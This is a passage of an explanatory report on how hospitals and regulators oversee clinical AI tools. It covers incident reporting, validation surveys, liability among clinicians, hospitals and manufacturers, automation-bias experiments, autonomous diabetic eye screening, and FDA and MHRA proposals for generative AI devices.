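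Clinicians will probably report only an AI tool's most frightening errors. The hospital also needs reports of minor errors, because 20 small errors of the same type may reveal a fault that one dramatic error doesn't. A thumbs-down button beside the output would let clinicians flag an error in a second. A click gives safety staff much less information than a full report, but they can follow up when a tool suddenly gets many clicks.

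A tool with no reported problems may be excellent, or its users may have stopped checking it. Similarly, if reports rise after a training session, users may be checking the tool more carefully rather than seeing it perform worse.

### Suspension and retirement

If monitoring or incident reports show a serious problem, someone has to be able to switch the tool off. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan for this before launch, including how care will continue without the tool. For a worklist triage tool, staff may simply read scans in the order they arrive. Finding a substitute for an ambient scribe is harder if the hospital has shortened appointments because doctors no longer write their own notes.

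A hospital can fail to take an AI tool out of use because nobody knows who has the authority to do so, particularly at night, or because the people who could decide are reluctant to lose a tool they paid for. Each clinician then has to decide whether to use it, and some will keep relying on it after others have stopped.

### Guidance, certification and the radiology programmes

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance on 17 September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It tells hospitals to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of patients for a test, so a hospital that tested a tool on 20 patients could claim to have followed it. It also doesn't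 specify how inaccurate a tool must be before a hospital should stop using it.

On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks, developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, that provide more detailed controls, examples and resources. The first step in the policy playbook is to make an inventory of current tools, according to a presentation by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State.

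The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification a few days later. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, and is open to organisations that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. On 29 July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. Patients there can conclude that the system has a process for catching a bad sepsis alarm, but they can't conclude that the alarm itself is good, because the programme doesn't certify individual tools.

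Radiology has done more to measure performance. The American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI* programme recognises sites that have a governance group and an inventory, review tools before choosing them, document training and monitor results. Sites must also join Assess-AI, a national registry where they can compare their tools' performance with other sites'. The college's *Site Attestation Information* also requires sites to give local users each model's instructions for use, which may otherwise never reach clinicians.

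ARCH-AI recognition relies on sites' own attestations, which are a weaker check than an inspection. The registry may matter more because it already provides a form of the pooled testing that small hospitals need. It automatically collects data from certain imaging tools and can reveal a trend sooner than one hospital could find it alone. It doesn't help a nurse using a sepsis score, but Joyce and colleagues suggest similar registries for other tools.

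### What hospitals do now, and what it costs

The best figures on actual practice come from a federal analysis of a survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. This category includes risk scores and scheduling predictions. Of the hospitals that used it:

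| Check using the hospital's or health system's own data | Did it for at least a few models | Did it for all or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported on an earlier study that put the 2023 figures lower, at 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are close to the shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year (63% and 44%), so the two sources probably agree.

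The "didn't know" answers are worrying because the survey usually went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. In about one hospital in seven, the respondent didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluation. That can provide useful cross-checks, but it also makes it easier for each to assume that another is doing the work.

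The 82% seems to conflict with a remark by Robert Califf, who said when he led the FDA that he didn't believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. He may have been exaggerating, but he and the hospitals could both be right, because the survey didn't ask how many patients a hospital's tests included, whether it looked for missed cases or what it did about a bad result. The hospitals also described their own work, and only about half of those invited responded.

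A Stanford audit of two AI models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work spread over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American. At that rate, a hospital with 60 tools would need about 3,450 hours to audit each one once, roughly a year's full-time work for two people. A tool updated twice a year would probably change before its audit ended. Later audits might go faster once staff have a method, and many of the 60 tools wouldn't need one so thorough. Ganesh and colleagues found that clinicians often did AI governance work without pay, and that some hospitals relied on medical students or junior doctors, who soon move on.

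Small hospitals have the least capacity for this work. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 76% of those in a multi-hospital system had tested it for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. For monitoring after launch, the figures were 62% and 38%. These percentages appear to count hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, since a hospital in a system could say yes if the system had tested the model on data from its other hospitals. Even this non-local testing is more than most independent hospitals can draw on.

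The American Hospital Association told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many patients who can't pay) may lack the staff and technology to manage complex AI, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It asked for closer monitoring of high-risk devices, lighter duties for the rest, and better ways to report AI-specific problems. It also raised the possibility of funding for training and technical help. The association has an interest in keeping its members' duties light, but the survey and the sample-size calculation support its point about small hospitals. An independent hospital with 20 cases a year can't measure a tool's sensitivity precisely, however much it spends. It needs data from other hospitals, and participants in Ganesh and colleagues' study said hospitals are discouraged from sharing data by fear of legal claims and damage to their reputations.

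## Who answers for an error: clinician, hospital or manufacturer

Hospitals have reason to fear legal claims because courts have decided very little about who should pay when a clinician and an AI tool together harm a patient. Manufacturers usually assume that a clinician will check the tool's output, which makes the clinician the obvious person to blame. Several recent papers argue that clinicians can't do what this supervisory role requires.

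### Why a clinician may be a poor last safeguard

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that physicians are poorly prepared to make sure AI works for the patient in front of them. Most lack the expertise to evaluate it, and they have little time to check its results, especially in hospitals with less money. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price adds that the right expert is often missing. A clinic with no ophthalmologist gets little use from a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job if an ophthalmologist must check every answer.

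According to The Regulatory Review, Price proposes that, for now, regulators and hospitals define exactly what they expect of the clinician, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that it is accurate. Later, Price proposes, developers should test AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that clinics without specialists can use it safely. Experts would then audit random samples of its results.

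Toro-Tobon and colleagues put more weight on who benefits. They argue that nobody can both care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex AI, yet the current model makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of safety while developers get their products into use faster. Hardian Health, writing from inside the industry, similarly complains that some manufacturers rely on clinician review to keep their product in a lower risk class. If this criticism is right, developers should have to show that a product is safe when busy clinicians use it in practice.

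*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, addresses unfairness as well as accuracy. It argues that human oversight fails because AI can spread existing inequalities on a huge scale, because a single reviewer can't detect some of the resulting harms, and because clinicians work under too much pressure to question the output. Blaming the individual clinician then hides the part that institutions played. Uniklinikum Dresden's playful retelling, *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog*, includes the paper's example of a US algorithm that learned from past healthcare costs. The algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed because they had used less care for structural reasons and so had cost less.

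Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one contribution to a discussion, that communities help govern it and be able to suspend harmful systems, and that the organisations that design and deploy it take on more of the legal liability.

The premises about expertise and time fit the evidence well. Only 24% of the FDA summaries described earlier gave a device's sensitivity, and in the illustrative calculation, carefully checking 30 outputs took half an hour a day. Price expects physicians' knowledge to improve as medical schools teach AI, but doesn't expect this to end automation bias. The second Lahore trial supports him, because wrong advice still made physicians with 20 hours of AI training perform worse.

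The CORA experiment also gives an idea of how many errors clinicians stop. The physicians were an unreliable safeguard, finishing with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, about a third. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right.

The claim about hidden unfairness is also arithmetically plausible. Suppose a tool misses 10% of sick patients in one ethnic group and 30% in another. A doctor who sees ten sick patients from each group in a year would have, on average, one missed case in the first group and three in the second. She might never learn of them, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A hospital with 1,000 sick patients from each group would have about 100 missed cases in the first group and 300 in the second, a difference that is hard to overlook if anyone counts. A community board would need the same counts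 to know which system to suspend.

### The case for keeping clinicians responsible

A clinician often knows things the tool doesn't. A nurse may know that an alarming blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff, or that a confused patient has been confused for years. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives this situational awareness as a reason AI can't currently replace clinicians. Most of the experiments described earlier gave the clinician and the AI the same written case or image, so they couldn't measure this advantage. Clinicians may therefore catch more errors on a ward than the CORA figures suggest, at least when the error concerns the patient's circumstances.

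Professional opinion mostly favours keeping clinicians in charge. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) says, "Humans remain responsible." *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, calls the human in the loop the best way to protect patients, limit liability and preserve clinical reasoning, though this is a recommendation and not the result of a trial.

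Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, defends the clinician's role on legal grounds. An AI tool can outperform doctors on average but do worse for a minority group, so its average performance shouldn't decide who was negligent. Berz would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker, but wants legal responsibility to depend on the institution's validation of the tool and on whether anyone can explain its output. Critics such as Abulibdeh and colleagues also want institutions to answer for their tools, so their position is closer to Berz's than it first appears.

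*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. The British public is more divided about AI itself. Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare* describes research by King's College London in which about two in five people supported its use in NHS clinical decisions and about as many opposed it. Patients' wish for oversight is a good reason to offer it, but it isn't evidence that oversight catches errors.

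Doctors are even more in favour. In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The article also quotes opponents of this view. Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, health technology executive Neal Khosla and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that human review may make results worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. Both sides have something to gain, as doctors want to keep their authority and investors want to sell AI.

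Physicians in the CORA experiment failed to use 67 right answers, which fits the Khoslas' and Emanuel's argument. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can beat people who use it, but warns that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A doctor also has to find out what is wrong with a patient before anyone can write up the case.

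### Whether responsibility makes clinicians more careful

People sometimes defend the clinician's liability on the ground that it keeps her alert. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a version of this idea with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and could revise her own if they disagreed. The groups differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility:

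| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, although the confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. Equal responsibility seemed to make physicians less accurate, though this could be due to chance, and it clearly widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians may make less effort when they share the blame, but the study didn't measure effort.

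The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points, but each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu also don't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so the gain may have come partly from physicians accepting more good advice. Reminders could lose their effect as clinicians see more of them. The reminder appeared while the physician could still change her mind, whereas a lawsuit, though much more frightening, comes months or years after the decision.

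### What the law says now

In the United States, Britain and much of the EU, a patient who sues a clinician usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused the injury. A faulty tool doesn't excuse the clinician. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that medical defence organisations in Britain told doctors to treat AI as "just another tool". English courts take professional bodies' guidance into account when deciding what a reasonable doctor would do, so a royal college could influence how much checking the law requires.

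Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own. In the United States, liability for employees usually covers nurses, but many physicians are independent contractors. To hold a hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, a patient may have to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. Hospitals also have a duty to choose competent staff. A patient might argue that hospitals should choose AI with similar care, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

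Courts would probably compare the hospital's care with that of an average hospital. If few hospitals test their AI properly, one that doesn't test it may not look negligent. But in the 2024 survey described earlier, most hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least a few models for accuracy, so a hospital that had checked none would be in a weaker position. Avoiding record-keeping is also risky. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

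A hospital should bear more of the responsibility when it chooses the tool. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, written for Australian hospitals, distinguishes an LLM that a doctor uses on her own initiative from one that her hospital has endorsed. With an endorsed LLM, the health service takes on more responsibility for validation, training and oversight, while the doctor still answers for how she applies the output. Under EU law, hospitals will have to appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system. According to *The EU AI Act*, these people must have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off, which a junior doctor who can only click "accept" or "override" lacks.

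Patients can also sue manufacturers for negligence, but product liability is often more useful to them because they have to prove that the product was defective, not that its maker was careless. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, and have tended to regard the software as advice to a physician, who makes the decision. Having a clinician involved can therefore help protect the manufacturer, which is some of the best support for the claim that keeping a human in the loop moves responsibility from developers to doctors.

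FDA authorisation may also protect a manufacturer, depending on the route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had denied that protection to a 510(k) device, partly because the 510(k) route tests equivalence, not safety. Nearly all the devices on the FDA's AI list came through 510(k), so few AI manufacturers have this protection.

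British patients face a different obstacle because courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, as Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. AI inside a smart fridge would be covered as part of the fridge, but a standalone diagnostic program probably wouldn't. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules. The EU has already revised its product liability law to include software, and member states have until December 2026 to implement it.

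Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* warns that doctors could become a "liability sink" for harm caused by a defective product. Medical Protection wants the law to protect clinicians and the NHS from the cost of such claims without delaying compensation for patients. It has a financial interest because it helps doctors meet the cost of claims. Patients also have an interest, because an insured doctor is easy to find, whereas a software company may be abroad or bankrupt, and the patient may struggle to get the information needed to prove a defect. Any reform that protects doctors without giving patients someone else to claim from would leave patients worse off.

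Hospitals may also have to pay for a manufacturer's error under a contract they signed. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform.

Very few court decisions show how liability for AI errors works in practice. A 2024 legal review found no American case that had directly settled liability for healthcare AI, and Phillips wrote in June 2026 that England and Wales still had no body of case law on the subject. Most lawyers therefore reason from older cases about ordinary software and medical devices. New legislation hasn't filled the gap either. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that only four of 50 countries surveyed in the World Health Organization's European region had liability standards for AI in health. In Britain, a national commission on healthcare AI called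 for evidence, and between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

### To follow or to override

Suppose an AI tool recommends an unusual drug for a patient with migraine, while most doctors would prescribe a standard one. There are four possible outcomes:

| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Patient | Doctor's likely legal position |
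|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Recovers | No injury, so no claim |
| Right | Overrides it | Gets worse on the standard drug | Usually safe, because she gave standard care |
| Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm from the unusual drug | At risk, because she departed from standard care |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Recovers | No injury, so no claim |

A doctor whose AI recommends a nonstandard drug is legally safest if she ignores the advice, even when it is better. If the AI recommends the standard drug, she is safest following it. Providing standard care protects her in both situations, whether or not the AI is right. This could change if doctors come to follow AI so routinely that courts treat following it as standard care.

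Ordinary people may be more forgiving. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 people cases like these in which the patient came to harm. Participants typically didn't think a physician should be liable for following unusual AI advice, and they were more divided about physicians who rejected it. But real jurors would hear expert witnesses, and most claims never reach a jury.

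Doctors have more reason to agree with the AI when they read scans, where there is no standard drug to fall back on. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient has a brain bleed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were also less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed, so agreement can protect her even when both are wrong.

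Doctors who fear a lawsuit may order more tests. In the general practice described earlier, a family doctor who refers all 108 flagged patients sends 99 people for unnecessary tests, but none of them is likely to sue her. If she overrides the flags she considers false and is wrong about one, she may be sued.

Telling jurors an AI's error rates may reduce this pressure. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors judged radiologists less severely when the jurors knew those rates. If a hospital had recorded that 11 in 12 flags were false, a doctor could cite that record to explain why she dismissed one.

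The radiologist can also read the scan twice. In an experiment about a missed brain bleed, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Both radiologists missed the same bleed, so the jurors were responding to the effort, not the result. But more than half still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice, and a second reading would use up time that the AI was supposed to save.

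### Screening for diabetic eye disease without a specialist

If neither the clinician nor the law can be relied on to make review work, some tools might be safer without it. The best-known example is Digital Diagnostics' IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, without a clinician having to interpret the images first.

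Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people with diabetes have the test, 100 of them have eye disease that needs a specialist, and the software has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. It refers 177 people, 87 of whom have the disease, and the other 823 are due back in a year. A specialist who had to confirm every result would read 1,000 sets of photographs, but without that requirement she sees only the 177 people who were referred.

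The software also misses 13 people, and nobody looks at their photographs again that year. Price's random audits would find few of them, because a specialist who checked 100 of the 823 negative results would expect to find one or two. But audits across many clinics could show whether the miss rate was rising.

The family doctor no longer has to judge photographs she can't read, but she must still use the software only on suitable patients. Someone who suddenly loses vision, for example, needs a specialist whatever the result. She also has to remember that a negative result doesn't rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, and make sure that referred patients get an appointment. Her training prepares her for these tasks, but not for checking the software's diagnosis.

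Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries arising from its system, IDx-DR. The promise matters because IDx-DR came to market through the De Novo route, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that route shields a manufacturer from claims under state law. It gives patients someone to claim from and the company a financial reason to find its own errors. It probably wouldn't help a patient harmed by a clinic's mistake, such as losing a referral letter.

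Accepting liability can also distort how a manufacturer sets its software's threshold for flagging disease. A company that pays for missed disease but not for unnecessary referrals has a reason to flag more people. Suppose the software screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the company lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises from 87% to 95% and specificity falls from 90% to 75%. The software would miss 5 people instead of 13 but send 225 healthy people to a specialist instead of 90. That might be worthwhile where appointments are plentiful but not where patients already wait six months, so someone other than the manufacturer should have a say in the threshold.

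Hardian Health wants more manufacturers to claim that clinicians can "rely" on their products, and cites Skin Analytics as one that has, though it acknowledges that such claims require stronger evidence. The approach suits diabetic eye screening because the question is narrow, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient with a false negative may still be diagnosed the following year. Sepsis can kill within days, so if a device misses it, there may be no time for another test. Clinician review is even harder to drop for an LLM that answers any medical question, because nobody can test it in advance on everything a doctor might ask.

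## What regulators propose

The FDA has begun to consider how it could test medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes large language models. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, was published to collect comments. It is not guidance or law, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

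These devices have barely reached the market, and the FDA had still authorised none by September. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as an LLM device, but describes it as a conversation built around a fixed protocol. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that two other tools, which draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists, have received "breakthrough" status, which helps with development and review but doesn't permit sale.

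### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. One measures how far the function directs or takes action, and has four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
2. It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts by itself.

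The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence for functions that score high on these axes. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on adjusting a patient's insulin would rank high, although both functions only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

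The FDA would judge an output by what it does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the standard method for assessing device risk, which considers how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A more independent function gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Clinicians would benefit because manufacturers would have to test high-risk functions more before clinicians used them. But the scale treats supervised action as less risky than autonomous action, which is true only if supervisors catch errors.

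Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders and 20 of them are wrong. A doctor who catches 90% of the errors lets 2 through. If she catches a third, she lets about 13 through. Physicians given a wrong answer by CORA still finished with the right one about a third of the time. A manufacturer could put the software at the same level in both cases by adding a "confirm" button. To assign a supervised function to the right level, the FDA would need to know how many of its errors supervisors catch.

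The agency already suggests that a function aimed at patients may belong higher on the consequences axis because patients can't check its output. A family doctor who can't read a thyroid ultrasound is in much the same position when a tool reads one for her.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that developers can't use the axes to determine whether their software is a device. The FDA also hasn't said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

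### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for devices that have too many possible inputs to test them all. The approach is similar to how medical schools assess students. Schools examine students' knowledge, supervise their practice and assess them again later, without testing them on every patient they might meet.

The manufacturer would start with benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients. It would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the product runs. Innolitics lists ten elements, several of which bear directly on supervision:

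- The device should recognise an emergency and escalate it, but it fails if it sends everyone to hospital.
- It should express uncertainty. False confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.
- It should give consistent results when users repeat or reword a question.
- If it carries out tasks by itself, it should stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible.
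- Its communication should suit its users, a category in which the FDA includes automation bias.

If a device passed, the clinician would no longer have some basic doubts, such as whether it is up to date with the current guidelines or can convert a dose for a child. She would still have to decide whether its answer fits her patient.

Benchmarking can't show how a device works in a real clinic, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation" by one of five methods. Only some of them could reveal whether clinicians catch the device's errors:

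| Method | What happens | Could it measure how well clinicians catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | No, because nobody acts on the output |
| Shadow deployment, or silent running | The device processes live data, but the treating clinicians don't see the output | No |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Only if clinicians use the device during the test |
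| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge real cases | Not directly, because they are acting as examiners |
| Prospective study | People use the device in care while researchers collect data | Yes, if the researchers record the errors and what users did about them |

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. A device could therefore reach hospitals as a supervised tool without anyone having tested how well clinicians supervise it. Benchmarking for automation bias wouldn't test this either, since a test without clinicians may show that an answer is suitably cautious, but not that a tired doctor will question it.

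The choice of comparison matters too. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a device might have to match the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". Suppose the median clinician gets 80 of 100 cases right and a device gets 88. The device would pass, but the specialist in the earlier example, who got 95 right alone, could do worse with it. The FDA also raises the possibility of testing the clinician and the device as a team, which would reveal this problem. The test would need to include the device's intended users, because the same device can help a family doctor and mislead a specialist.

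Lenz objects that the FDA hasn't explained how manufacturers should set the requirements for a device whose outputs vary, although the pass marks would depend on those requirements. The FDA acknowledges that a model's training data may include questions from public benchmarks, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks regularly, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs.

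Sampling could detect a rise in a device's error rate that an individual clinician can't. Suppose that 2% of a device's outputs are wrong, and an update raises this to 4%. Reviewers who check 100 outputs a month would find about 4 errors instead of 2, but they would find 4 or more in about one month in seven even if the rate were still 2%. If they checked 1,000 outputs a month and investigated whenever they found at least 30 errors, they would catch the doubling about 95% of the time, with a false alarm in about 2% of months. At one minute per output, this would take about 17 hours a month, however many hospitals used the device.

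Reviewers can find only errors that show up in the record. They may not notice that a scribe left out something the patient said unless they also have the recording.

Innolitics strongly favours replacing studies before sale with monitoring afterwards. It argues that an early study tests one version of the model on one group of patients, that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. Innolitics sells development and regulatory services to such companies, but its point about versions is sound, because a device that changes twice a year soon differs from the version that was studied.

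The objection is that clinicians have to use the device while the evidence is still being collected. If a manufacturer expects 2% of outputs to be wrong but 4% are, and hospitals use the device 50,000 times a month, clinicians will receive 1,000 more wrong outputs than expected in the first month. They would be the main safeguard when the least is known about the device. The exchange could therefore increase their burden at first and reduce it later.

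An FDA pilot, TEMPO, already does this on a small scale. According to MedTech Dive, it lets companies collect data from real use without first meeting the usual authorisation requirements. One participating company uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

Monitoring is harder when another company controls the foundation model. That company might change the model without the device manufacturer requesting it, so a doctor could get different answers from one day to the next. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the options the FDA is considering for device changes in general range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change.

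The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file" in which a model's developer could describe the model's training data and known failures in health care, and commit to giving notice of updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The FDA would keep the file confidential, so the file could improve the agency's review without giving clinicians any information. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

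None of this will change a clinician's work soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance took years more. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, says the goal this time is also formal guidance. Some of the proposals may require Congress to act. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new powers, while the testing proposals seem to fit existing processes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will readily accept less evidence before sale, because its staff have been reluctant to do so even for devices where existing guidance allows it.

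### What providers and developers told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

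This argument is strong when applied to the parts of a device that only its developer can see or change. Unlike a doctor, the developer has the test results, can compare errors across hundreds of hospitals, and can repair the software. Provider groups also have an interest in the outcome, since their members would face fewer claims if developers faced more.

However, a developer may not know that one hospital's blood results arrive an hour late, or that an emergency department has started testing everyone on arrival. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

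The American Medical Association (AMA) has suggested how to divide responsibility for AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. Its framework of 13 October, which Kallur describes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under this framework, if a sepsis alarm failed, the manufacturer might answer for a fault in the model, and the hospital for setting the threshold too high. The nurse might answer for ignoring an alarm, but not for one that never sounded. The framework isn't binding, and people will disagree about what each participant knew.

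Business groups have put more emphasis on the harm that poor regulation could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks the FDA to refine them. It warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access, discourage investment or help foreign competitors. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. That may improve care, but it may also suit manufacturers, because a clinician's involvement can help protect them in court.

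Individual companies are less worried. MedTech Dive quotes the head of Aidoc, which makes one of the report-drafting tools, as saying guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive wants the FDA to lead because he fears a patchwork of rules otherwise.

ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes the PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that is open for comment until 1 December 2026. The bill would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under ONC, the agency that certifies electronic records, and it would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Clearer boundaries would help a doctor who can't tell whether her tool is a medical device. But she might learn less about any tools that moved to ONC, which has just ended its model card requirement.

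### Learner plates in Britain

Britain's recommendations are more developed, though they aren't law either. The regulator, the MHRA, published them on 10 September in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). A hospital doctor and a general practitioner led the Commission, an advisory body the MHRA had set up a year earlier.

The Commission's call for evidence received 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls usually care more about the subject than most, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

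The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares it to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. The MHRA would give it fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice.

Clinicians elsewhere wouldn't have to discover a new device's worst faults themselves, but the burden on clinicians at the first sites could grow. If "close supervision" meant that a busy doctor checked every output, the learner stage would depend on the same vigilance that has failed in experiments. It would be safer for a separate team to count errors, including the cases the device missed.

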